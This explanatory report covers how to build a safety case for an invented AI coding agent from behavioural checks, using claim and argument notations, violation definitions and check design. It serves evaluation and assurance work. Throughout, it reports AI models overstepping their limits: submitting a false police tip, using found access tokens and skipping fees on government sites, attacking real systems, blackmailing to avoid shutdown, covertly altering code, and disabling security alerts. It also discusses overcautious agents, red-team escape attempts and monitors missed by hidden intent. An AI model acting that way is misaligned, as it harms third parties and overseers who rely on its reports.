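# Building a safety case for an AI agent from groups of behavioural checks

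## What a safety case is and what a behavioural check measures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military equipment, railways and aircraft, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been trying to write them for AI. Some of the evidence for AI safety cases comes from behavioural checks, which are tests that put an AI agent in a set of scenarios and record whether it shows one defined behaviour, such as changing files that nobody asked it to touch.

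Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, as a response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and leave operators to show how their plants met them, instead of checking compliance with detailed rules. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a fast-changing technology know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules would lag behind it. Other industries followed after disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The much-cited definition of a safety case comes from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, and aviation has standards and guidelines for safety cases too.

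Safety cases have a mixed record. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 described how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, and that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking.

A safety case names a system, a use and a setting because safety depends on all three. A car that is safe on a road may be dangerous on a hillside. With AI it is easy to leave these things vague. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that its outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the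 language model alone or also the memory, tools and guardrails around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android and Search. An argument that is strong enough for deployment to one research team may be far too weak for deployment across the company.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also defines a safety case as applying to one particular training or deployment context. It expects the evidence to include experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, facts about the organisation, and failed attempts to break the safety measures. A failed attack counts as evidence only if the attackers were capable and wanted to succeed, so AISI wants a separate argument that they were and did. In 2024, AISI thought full safety cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible,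 and it set out to publish sketches of them. OpenAI adopted the idea for its training runs in September 2026 but still called it an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Even an unfinished safety case is useful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that once developers write down their reasoning step by step, they and outsiders can find the weak steps.

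### Claims, arguments and evidence

In an invented example used throughout this report, a software company wants to give a coding agent work on the company's own code. The company claims that the agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning the actions, systems and data that its principals (the people it works for) have permitted for a task. In a real case, OpenAI dropped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model would push ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turn to outside tools even where that might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

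One small piece of the company's case might look like this.

| Box | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the agent works on a ticket in the main repository, it changes no file outside the folder that the ticket names. |
| Argument | The test tickets resemble the tickets the agent will receive, and the log captures every file change, so the tests would probably have exposed a habit of straying. |
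| Evidence | The log of file changes from the test runs. |

A claim is a statement precise enough to be true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and the reason for that connection is called the warrant.

Separating the claim, the argument and the evidence lets a critic identify which one is weak. If the log stopped recording halfway through, the evidence is faulty. If the test tickets were tidier than real ones, the argument fails even though the log is fine. The claim may also be true but too narrow, because it covers changing files and not reading them. None of these problems would be visible in a report that said only "the agent passed its scope tests".

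Two notations for drawing such structures are in common use. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) comes from the safety consultancy Adelard and uses the boxes above. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows a writer to omit the argument box and link a claim directly to its support when the intended audience understands the step well. That is reasonable for a wiring certificate, but it would be a mistake for an AI agent, because most of the dispute is about the step from test results to future conduct.

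Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals", and circles hold references to evidence, called "solutions". Parallelograms hold "strategies", which describe how lower goals support a higher one. Other symbols hold context, justifications and assumptions. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

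In GSN, a solution can attach only to a goal, never directly to a strategy. To redraw the coding example with a strategy, the company must therefore add a second, lower claim that *in the test runs, the agent changed no file outside the named folder*. The log supports that claim almost by itself. The strategy then has to link what happened in the tests to what will happen on real tickets, which is a much larger inference, and the diagram shows it explicitly.

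Neither notation guarantees a good argument. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. Similarly, ISO/IEC's standard on systems and software assurance requires a case to contain a top claim, argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but does not set requirements for their quality. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, complained of yards-long GSN charts that had become an end in themselves.

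### What an agent adds to a model

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model together with the tools, permissions, memory and software that let it act over many steps. These additions change what testers need to look for. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a system that uses tools and works through several steps may show no sign of a risk in its answer to any single question.

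An agent's permissions affect what its safety case must cover. Suppose a company first gives its coding agent read-only access. If the agent tries to edit another team's file, the file system blocks the edit, and the worst result is an error message. The company then gives the agent a write token and a deployment key. The same attempt would now change a service that customers are using. The old safety case no longer covers the system, even though the model is the same.

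Settings that look minor can also affect results. AISI has shown that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A test result therefore applies to the configuration tested, and anyone who applies it to different tools, permissions or limits should explain why the difference does not matter.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The method requires decision-makers to show that they understand, among other things, a description of the system and its surroundings before they approve a deployment. They also found that such a company would benefit from a ready-made safety case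 for the model it buys, on which it could build its own, but that frontier developers do not currently supply one.

### Capability, propensity and four ways to gather evidence

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is how often the system does it in given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the difference as what a subject can do versus what it tends to do. Capabilities and propensities need different tests.

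In the usual model of capability, the chance that a subject succeeds at a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is its ability and $b$ the difficulty of the task. More ability always helps. Propensities rarely work like that. A coding agent with too little readiness to act asks permission before every edit and finishes nothing, while one with too much tidies up somebody else's database. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) replaces the single difficulty with an interval from $b_l$ to $b_u$, so that a subject does best when its propensity $\theta$ falls between the two ends. The ordinary capability model is a special case. The researchers tried the model on four traits, among them risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in task performance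 when their propensities differed.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, to shift the model's propensity along a scale from −3 to +3 before scoring its answers. If a paragraph of instructions can change a propensity, a rate cited in a safety case may not hold under a different system prompt.

A behavioural check measures propensity. Testers write scenarios, run the agent on each one or more times, and count the runs in which the behaviour appears. For example, *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to dangerous tools and recorded whether they used those tools under pressure. It found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity, and that smarter models were not inherently safer under pressure. Those results cover only models from 2025, but they are a good reason not to treat a high capability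 score as a substitute for a behavioural check.

In a capability test, by contrast, testers want the system to succeed if it can. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rested on tests of this kind, which measured how well the model could act stealthily and reason about its own situation. If a system cannot do something even when it tries, how often it would choose to do it doesn't matter. But inability is hard to show. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully), and a failed test is direct evidence only about performance. The company cannot argue from inability for the invented coding agent anyway, because editing a file in the wrong folder takes no more skill than editing one in the right folder. It must argue from what the agent tends to do, or from permissions that stop it.

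Red-teamers look for a way to make the system fail, and they change tactics as they learn. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such exercise, in which OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside a sealed research environment, or contact agents they have been isolated from. One success proves that an escape is possible. The share of attempts that succeed is weak evidence of how often the system would fail in ordinary use, because the attackers chose the attempts.

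Live monitoring covers real work, so there is no question of whether the tasks are realistic. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools. But the agent is already acting by the time it is monitored, and monitoring can miss misbehaviour, for instance when a model does not write its intention to cheat into its reasoning. Before a first release to outside customers, there is also no record of how they use the agent. A company deciding on that release therefore relies on behavioural checks partly because nothing better is available.

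### One behaviour within a whole system

A safety case for the agent in the example is more likely to be worth reading if it focuses on one behaviour than if it tries to show that the agent is safe in every respect. In a focused case, the claim can be exact, the scenarios can explore the behaviour in depth, and a reviewer can keep the whole argument in mind. Habli and colleagues favour whole-system cases but grant that a narrow focus yields stronger and more detailed evidence. Most entries listed in AISI's *Safety Cases* also address one risk or one line of argument, such as safeguards against misuse or the claim that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks.

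AISI described the cyber piece as a proof of concept that covers only some of the relevant arguments. A full case would also argue, for example, that the organisation has a sound safety culture and staff with the right training.

Habli and colleagues at York developed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to set out a full safety case. At the top is an ethical argument, in which safety must be weighed against values such as fairness and human autonomy. An argument about the whole deployed system, covering hazards, monitoring and human oversight, supports it. Below that are arguments about the models inside the system, with separate templates for single-purpose and general-purpose models. Results from behavioural checks mostly serve as evidence in the general-purpose template. They support claims about the whole system only if the testers ran the agent with the tools and permissions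 it will have in deployment.

A focused safety case can leave out the larger part of the danger. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite this outage to show that severe harm requires only access to a privileged route and a failure of ordinary controls, not covert behaviour. A coding agent could cause the same kind of outage while doing exactly what its ticket permitted, so even a perfect case that the agent stays within its authorised scope would not address this risk.

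The narrow claim still has to be justified. The company's testers will produce a table showing, for each check, how many runs the agent made and how many contained a violation. But the claim is about tickets that nobody has written yet, so the safety case must explain how the test results justify it.

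## Defining the behaviour and choosing the checks that belong together

Nobody can test the statement "the agent is safe", because no set of test results would contradict it. Before the company can use its test runs to draw conclusions about future tickets, it needs a claim that the runs could prove wrong. It also needs checks that all bear on that claim, and it should choose them before it sees the results.

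In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats AI evaluations as experiments and asks what the experimenters measured and which claims the measurement supports. One of her examples is a lab test that finds less of a protein in treated cells. The treatment may have stopped the cells from making the protein, or they may have made as much as before and broken it down faster. Likewise, an agent that stayed within its limits in all 300 test runs may have a settled habit of doing so, or the tests may have included only limits that were easy to keep.

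### From "the agent is safe" to a claim

In the invented example, the company claims that its coding agent leaves its authorised scope in at most 1 task in 1,000. This claim leaves a lot undefined, so the company specifies seven things.

| Part of the claim | Wording for the coding agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Release 1.0: one model, one system prompt, one version of the surrounding software |
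| Tools | Code editor, terminal, test suite and ticket system; no web browser |
| Permissions | Read and write access to the main repository; no deployment key |
| Setting | Tickets that the company's own engineers write for the main repository |
| Period | 90 days from release, or until the model, tools or permissions change |
| Violation | The agent acts, or tries to act, outside what its principals have permitted for the task |
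| Tolerated rate | At most 1 task in 1,000 |

A new version of a model can behave very differently from an old one. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI and Anthropic later replayed the transcript. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its newer models started the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5. AISI was unsure whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at noticing a test. In either case, using the Mythos 5 rate to predict the newer models' behaviour would have greatly overestimated how often they started the attack.

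Tools and permissions belong in the claim because the same model can do far more damage with write access than with read-only access. Brinsa would reopen an agent's approval whenever its access changes, for instance when a supposedly contained agent turns out to have internet access.

The test setting can raise or lower the violation rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes cybersecurity evaluations as unusually likely to produce bad behaviour, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times. A violation rate from such a test is weak evidence of how often an agent will misbehave while correcting a date format in its own company's repository.

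The period a claim covers is easy to forget. Without an end date, the claim gradually comes to cover a system that nobody tested, as the code grows and engineers start to write different tickets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out coverage dates, the relevant models and definitions before making its claims. Those claims are qualitative, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". A figure such as 1 in 1,000 is easier to refute, which is an advantage, but it can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

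The figure should follow from the decision the tests will inform and the scenarios the company fears. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, a guide from a firm that builds security tests for AI models, recommends settling these, along with the thresholds that matter, before designing any tests. The guide is about capabilities, but the same order suits propensities. If the coding agent completes 1,000 tasks a week (an invented number), the claim allows about one violation a week. The company could tolerate that if the usual violation were a stray edit that a colleague reverts in a minute, but not if it were a deleted database. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes the severity of harm in what a safety evaluation measures, and a single rate ignores severity. The company would do well to make a separate, stricter claim about the worst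 violations, or to withhold the permissions that make them possible.

The word "task" needs a definition as well. Suppose the agent has a chance $p$ of straying at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over a task of $n$ steps, the chance of at least one violation is

$$P(\text{violation}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), a 10-step task goes wrong about 1 time in 1,000, which is just within the claim. A 500-step task goes wrong about 1 time in 20, which misses the claim by a factor of nearly 50. The claim therefore has to state what mix of short and long tasks it covers.

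### Hard cases for the definition of a violation

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why it is too narrow to define a violation as the agent breaking a rule in its instructions.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude wrote in the form that it "may have information regarding this case" and said it had seen someone nearby who matched the description. Brinsa notes that the page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields blank, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, and submitted the form. The police site marked the tip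 as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. If a violation means breaking a stated rule, this run contains none, unless a false lead in a murder inquiry counts as "destructive". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless lists the run under submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. It also reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

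The definition should therefore start from what the principals permitted, since nobody had permitted a false statement to the police. But principals never list everything they permit. A ticket that reads "fix the failing date test" does not mention opening the test file, and every run would fail if the definition made opening it a violation. The company needs a written rule for actions the principals didn't mention. For the coding agent, the rule might be that such an action is in scope only if it is on a list of routine steps, such as reading related files and running the tests, or if the agent asks and someone says yes. The company will get some of the list wrong, but reviewers can argue about it before testing starts, and a grader can apply it.

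In its work on agents that cheat in evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of the explicit rules or whether the model should have understood that intent. This works when the evaluator knows exactly what the test was for. But it is risky for a safety case to rely on unwritten intentions, because the company could decide afterwards what it had intended.

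Other cases from Anthropic's account test the rule for silence. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to work out where a photograph was taken. The model could not click its way through a government property map, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. For a statistics task, it requested a token from a state agency's site and pulled data without paying the required fee. No sensible list of routine steps includes using a credential that the agent happens to find, so both would count as violations. A coding agent could easily come across credentials too, because engineers leave passwords in code. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that its audits caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks.

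Honest mistakes are harder to classify. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. This should count as a violation, even though many people would forgive a colleague for it, because the alerts are off whatever the agent intended and the claim is about what the agent does.

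Testers are also poor judges of which mistakes are honest. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Brinsa writes that Anthropic at first thought Claude had attacked real targets in the first three because it believed they were part of the exercise. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that view because it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Mythos 5's recklessness worried the company most. Since a model's own developer can misjudge what it believed even with the transcripts, test results should not depend on the agent's beliefs.

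The reason for a violation is still worth recording in a separate column, because a misreading calls for clearer instructions, while recklessness calls for changes to the model. *Why did my model do that* investigated models that cheated, took shortcuts or deceived people about sabotaged evaluations, and tried to establish a motive for each. Such investigations can take much longer than grading a run, so they suit a handful of violations better than hundreds of runs.

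Failed attempts should count too. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes a test in which the company Robocurve asked three models controlling robot arms to do dangerous things, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. MolmoAct2, from the research institute Ai2, completed 6 of the 71 tasks it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97. MolmoAct2 never refused a task and completed so few because it was bad at them, so counting only completions would make it look much safer than the others. Similarly, if the company building the safety case ignored edits that the file system blocked, the agent's measured violation rate could jump when someone widened its permissions, even if it was attempting the same edits as before.

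Robocurve kept the 25 of its 300 trials that ended when an arm overheated, and scored 22 of them as failed attempts. Dropping those trials would have raised Astra's completion rate only from 61.9 to 64.5 percent. But where the tolerated rate is 1 in 1,000, a single discarded run could determine the outcome, so the company should decide in advance how to treat crashed runs.

Under the resulting longer definition for the invented coding agent, a run contains a violation if the agent issues any command that would read, change or send something beyond what the ticket, the written list or a principal's answer permits. The command counts whether or not it succeeds and whatever reason the agent gives. Considering such a command but not issuing it is not a violation.

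### Whether a check measures the behaviour

A company can apply that definition perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, uses a benchmark of "intelligence" as an example. A model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent if the benchmark has high construct validity, but otherwise the score may be irrelevant or misleading. The review warns that weak links between test tasks and what they are meant to measure lead to poorly supported scientific claims and to policy without solid evidence. It also offers a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

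Behaviour is harder to define and assess than ability. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, but *Toward a public science of model behavior* points out that open-ended situations have none, so it is hard to write down what appropriate behaviour would be and even harder to tell reliably whether a given action is an example of it. The tip form raises both difficulties.

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations on these matters. The best example they give of poor construct validity is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals but fail people in crisis, who may need support and directions to human help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests,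 alongside compliance with harmful ones. In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to help with legitimate questions but withhold the operational details that enable harm.

The coding agent has a similar problem. An agent that reads the ticket, says it is unsure and stops will never leave its authorised scope, so the company could release it with a perfect record and get no work out of it. More seriously, a somewhat overcautious agent may keep a clean record by giving up before it reaches the point where it might exceed its scope. The company should also record in how many runs the agent did the permitted work and in how many it reached the limit under test, because a run that never reached the limit is weak evidence that the agent respects it.

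Anthropic also warns against single-prompt tests. People can extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may respond well at first but fail several messages later. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the aim. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

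That grading rule also applies to agents. If the coding agent works properly for three hours and then edits another team's file, the run contains a violation. Short tests cannot replace long ones, partly because of the step arithmetic above and partly because an agent may forget a limit it read hours earlier.

Some of the guidance covers details that can change a score but should not, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open and the order of the answers. A score that changes with these details partly measures the test's layout. Anthropic also wants subject experts to help design the checks. For the coding agent, those are the engineers who own the repository and know which files people tend to change by mistake.

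A broad name makes it harder to see what a test measures. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a "Safety Index" that combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces the index by recalling recent incidents in which models pursued goals persistently, with harmful side effects. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. That follows Anthropic's advice on over-refusal, and Artificial Analysis calls it a first step. But the incidents often began with a harmless request. In one, Claude was asked to find the location of a photograph, which it should not have refused to do. A high place on the index would therefore be no evidence that a coding agent stays within its scope.

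### One behaviour or one label

Suppose the company searches its archive for every test with "scope" or "permissions" in the title. It might find a test of whether the agent edits forbidden files, a quiz about the company's access policy and a test of whether the agent admits its errors. An agent could do well on the last two, which measure knowledge and candour, and still edit forbidden files.

Published work also groups different behaviours under one name. Anthropic's report on "agentic misalignment" adds four failures to earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. In the new simulations, agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached people to disclose confidential information. The term is useful for drawing attention to a family of problems, but it gives no reason to think that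 a model which never mislabels transcripts will also refuse to help with fraud.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are another mixed group. Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* that Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that the model cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The photograph and the unpaid fee fit that description. The murder tip does not fit well, because nothing blocked Claude. It was free to choose its task and chose a bad one. A check made up of tasks blocked by restrictions would probably not have revealed that tendency.

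OpenAI sorts its alignment evaluations more finely, and its categories help show which checks belong in the coding agent's safety case. Tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials or exceed their permissions belong there because they directly measure whether an agent stays within its authorised scope. Tests of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents also belong, since a request from another agent does not extend what the principals have allowed. Tests of whether models mislead users about obstacles belong in a different safety case, even if the results are alarming.

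A facet is a distinct way or circumstance in which the behaviour can appear. For authorised scope, the facets include a limit stated in the ticket, an unstated limit, and an obstacle that the agent could remove by exceeding its scope. A check belongs in the group if it applies the common definition of a violation and tests a facet that can occur in the situations the claim covers. The company can decide this by reasoning alone, but it needs data to find out whether the checks measure one underlying tendency.

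Psychologists look for two patterns in such data. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests that should agree. If the company ran its checks on eight older versions of the agent, and the versions that strayed most in the stated-limits check also strayed most in the blocked-paths check, the two sets of results would probably have a common cause. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures that should be unrelated. If the violation rates merely followed each version's coding skill, the company might be measuring how far each version gets before it fails.

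This method fails when nearly every result is zero, because violation rates that stay at zero cannot rise and fall together. The company could then change the agent, for example by adding an instruction to finish every ticket no matter what, and see which violation rates go up. Anthropic's guidance would call this a causal test, which shows whether an intervention changed the behaviour, as opposed to an observational test, which records how a model behaves. If the new instruction raised violations only on blocked paths, the company should doubt that a single tendency explains the results of all its checks. A rise on every check would not prove that one does, because an agent that overreaches when instructed to may differ from one that does so without the instruction.

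Checks can also agree because they share a flaw. If the same person wrote every scenario from one template, the agent may react to the template. In the robot test, Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll and none of the other 80 requests. The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that investigations of confounded environments often uncover the confound but not the model's motives. The remedy for the coding agent is to write matched pairs of scenarios, such as the same ticket with and without the limit stated.

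The best evidence that a check is valid is that it predicts what happens in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that scored better on an evaluation also tended to do better in production, but the rates did not match. Some models followed warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, apparently because of what they inferred the evaluation was testing. The evaluation could therefore help to rank models and still give the wrong rate for each, which is a problem for a claim of 1 in 1,000 because that claim depends on the rate.

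Checks can belong in the same safety case even if their results disagree. The agent might be very good at ignoring instructions planted in files and careless about unstated limits, for unrelated reasons. The claim covers both circumstances, so the case needs both checks. But when checks do not share a cause, the company cannot use the results of one to support another, and it needs separate evidence for each facet. If they do share a cause, 300 clean runs on stated limits make it somewhat more likely that the agent would also behave well on long tasks, where the company has few runs.

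### Redundant checks and late choices

Some checks agree because they are nearly the same check. If the company reworded its tickets about stated limits and ran them again, it could add 300 runs to its total and learn almost nothing. Repeated runs of one scenario have a milder form of this problem, since they show how much the agent varies on that ticket but not how it would handle a different one. A second check of the same behaviour is worth adding when it is independent, with different authors, tickets and grader, because it can then expose a mistake in the first.

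A worse distortion comes from choosing the group after seeing the results. Take an invented agent that leaves its scope in 1 run in 200, five times the tolerated rate. If its runs are independent, the chance that a check of 300 runs finds no violation is

$$(1-0.005)^{300} \approx 0.22$$

If the company runs 20 such checks, it can expect about four to find no violations. It can then include only those four in a safety case and accurately report 1,200 runs without a violation.

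Few companies would do this so crudely. More likely, someone looks at the one check with bad results and sincerely notices that it was always a bit different from the rest. Perhaps the tickets were ambiguous, or the check was "really" about communication. Those may be good reasons, but nobody looks for similar problems in the checks that had good results.

The company can protect itself by writing down the claim, the definition, the list of checks and the rules for excluding runs before testing starts. It should then report every check it ran, including any it left out, and explain why it left them out. It should be free to add checks for problems it discovers later. OpenAI, for instance, gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, confirms what they find, and adds fixed evaluations to cover gaps in its existing tests. A check based on a known failure can fairly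 test whether a repair worked, but its violation rate will probably be higher than the rate in ordinary work because it targets something that had already gone wrong. To estimate a rate from a late check, the company should write new scenarios and start the count again.

### The five checks of the invented example

The company chooses five checks. In four, the agent attempts each of 30 scenarios 10 times, for 300 runs per check. The fifth, which tests long tasks, has only 40 runs because each run takes hours. All the figures are invented.

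- **Stated limits.** The ticket names the folder in which the agent may work, and the easiest solution lies within it.
- **Unstated limits.** The ticket leaves the limit out. In one scenario, the agent comes across an outdated setting in a shared file that another team owns. It can finish the ticket without touching that file. The agent should leave the setting alone, report it or ask, and a run counts as a violation if the agent changes the setting itself.
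- **Blocked path.** The agent cannot finish without breaking a stated limit, for example by using a password that someone left in the code. The correct result is an unfinished ticket and an explanation.
- **Planted instructions.** A file in the repository contains text that tells the agent to do something outside the ticket. The text does not come from the agent's principals, so it grants no permission.
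- **Long tasks.** The ticket states its limits at the start, and the work goes on for hours.

The table sets each check against the facets that it covers.

| Check (invented) | Runs | Violations | Limit stated | Limit unstated | Overstepping finishes the task | A file urges overstepping | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | 300 | 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Unstated limits | 300 | 6 | no | yes | no | no | no |
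| Blocked path | 300 | 0 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Planted instructions | 300 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Long tasks | 40 | 0 | yes | no | no | no | yes |

If the company had kept only the four checks that found no violations, it could have reported 940 clean runs. Because it fixed the list of checks in advance, its results include the 6 violations.

All 6 failures are in the only check that leaves the limit unstated. The other four checks always state the limit, which may explain their clean results. No check combines an unstated limit with an obstacle that the agent could get past by overstepping, although Mythos 5 was in roughly that position when it could not click through the property map.

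Six violations in 300 runs is 2 percent, or 20 times the tolerated rate. The claim could still be true, because it covers the company's whole mix of tickets, while every ticket in this check has an unstated limit. If the agent committed no violations on other tickets, the claim would hold as long as no more than 1 in 20 real tickets were like these. None of the five checks measures how common such tickets are.

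## Building the argument from the checks to the claim

The effect of the 6 violations on the company's claim depends on how its five checks support that claim. The argument fails if every check has to pass, but the company could ignore the violations if one good check were enough. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that Goal Structuring Notation, which would show the checks as five boxes under the claim, leaves it to expert judgement whether the claim needs all of them or only one. The company therefore has to state how its checks support the claim, and it has four main options.

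### Every facet must pass

The claim covers tickets of every kind, so the obvious argument splits it by facet:

$$(C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n) \Rightarrow C$$

Here $C$ is the overall claim, each $C_i$ is the claim that the agent behaves well enough in one facet, and $\wedge$ means "and". *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls this form a "complementary argument", because each premise covers only part of the overall claim.

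A short calculation shows why it works for a violation rate. Suppose the company sorts real tickets into kinds, so that each ticket belongs to exactly one. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all tickets and has a violation rate $p_i$, the overall rate is

$$p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

If no $p_i$ is above 1 in 1,000, $p$ cannot be either, whatever the shares are. This helps the company because it does not know the shares.

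*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out the warrant for an argument over a list, which requires evidence that the list is complete and that the claim carries over from the items to the whole. If one check fails, the argument fails. The claim may still be true, because a high rate on a rare kind of ticket can leave the average low, but the company has to find out how rare that kind is.

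This pattern misleads when facets combine. An agent might leave other teams' settings alone when the ticket doesn't mention them, and stop at a locked path when the ticket forbids going further. It would pass both checks, yet it might use a password it found in the code when it reaches a locked path and the ticket gives no instruction about going further. Both subclaims are true of the situations tested, but the list has no entry for the combination.

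### Any one of several barriers is enough

With barriers, the logic uses "or" ($\vee$) in place of "and":

$$(B_1 \vee B_2 \vee \dots \vee B_n) \Rightarrow \text{no harm}$$

Each $B_i$ asserts that one barrier holds, so harm occurs only if all the barriers fail at once. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of human review that catches what an automated content filter lets through. The warrant is that each barrier could stop the harm alone and that the barriers do not fail for the same reason. If a test shows that one barrier doesn't work, the others still support the conclusion, but with less margin.

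The five checks are not barriers for one another. For example, an agent that respects every stated limit can still damage a file that nobody told it to leave alone. A barrier argument for the coding agent needs something outside the agent, such as file permissions.

Suppose the agent tries to leave its scope on 1 in 50 tickets with unstated limits, as in the invented check, and the permission system misses 1 attempt in 100 (also invented). If the two failures are independent, an out-of-scope action gets through on 1 such ticket in 5,000. But suppose the permission system reads the permitted folder from the ticket and opens the whole repository when that field is blank. The permission system then fails on the same tickets where the agent strays, and the rate returns to 1 in 50. Testing the permission system on ordinary tickets would not have revealed the problem.

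### Independent lines of evidence converge

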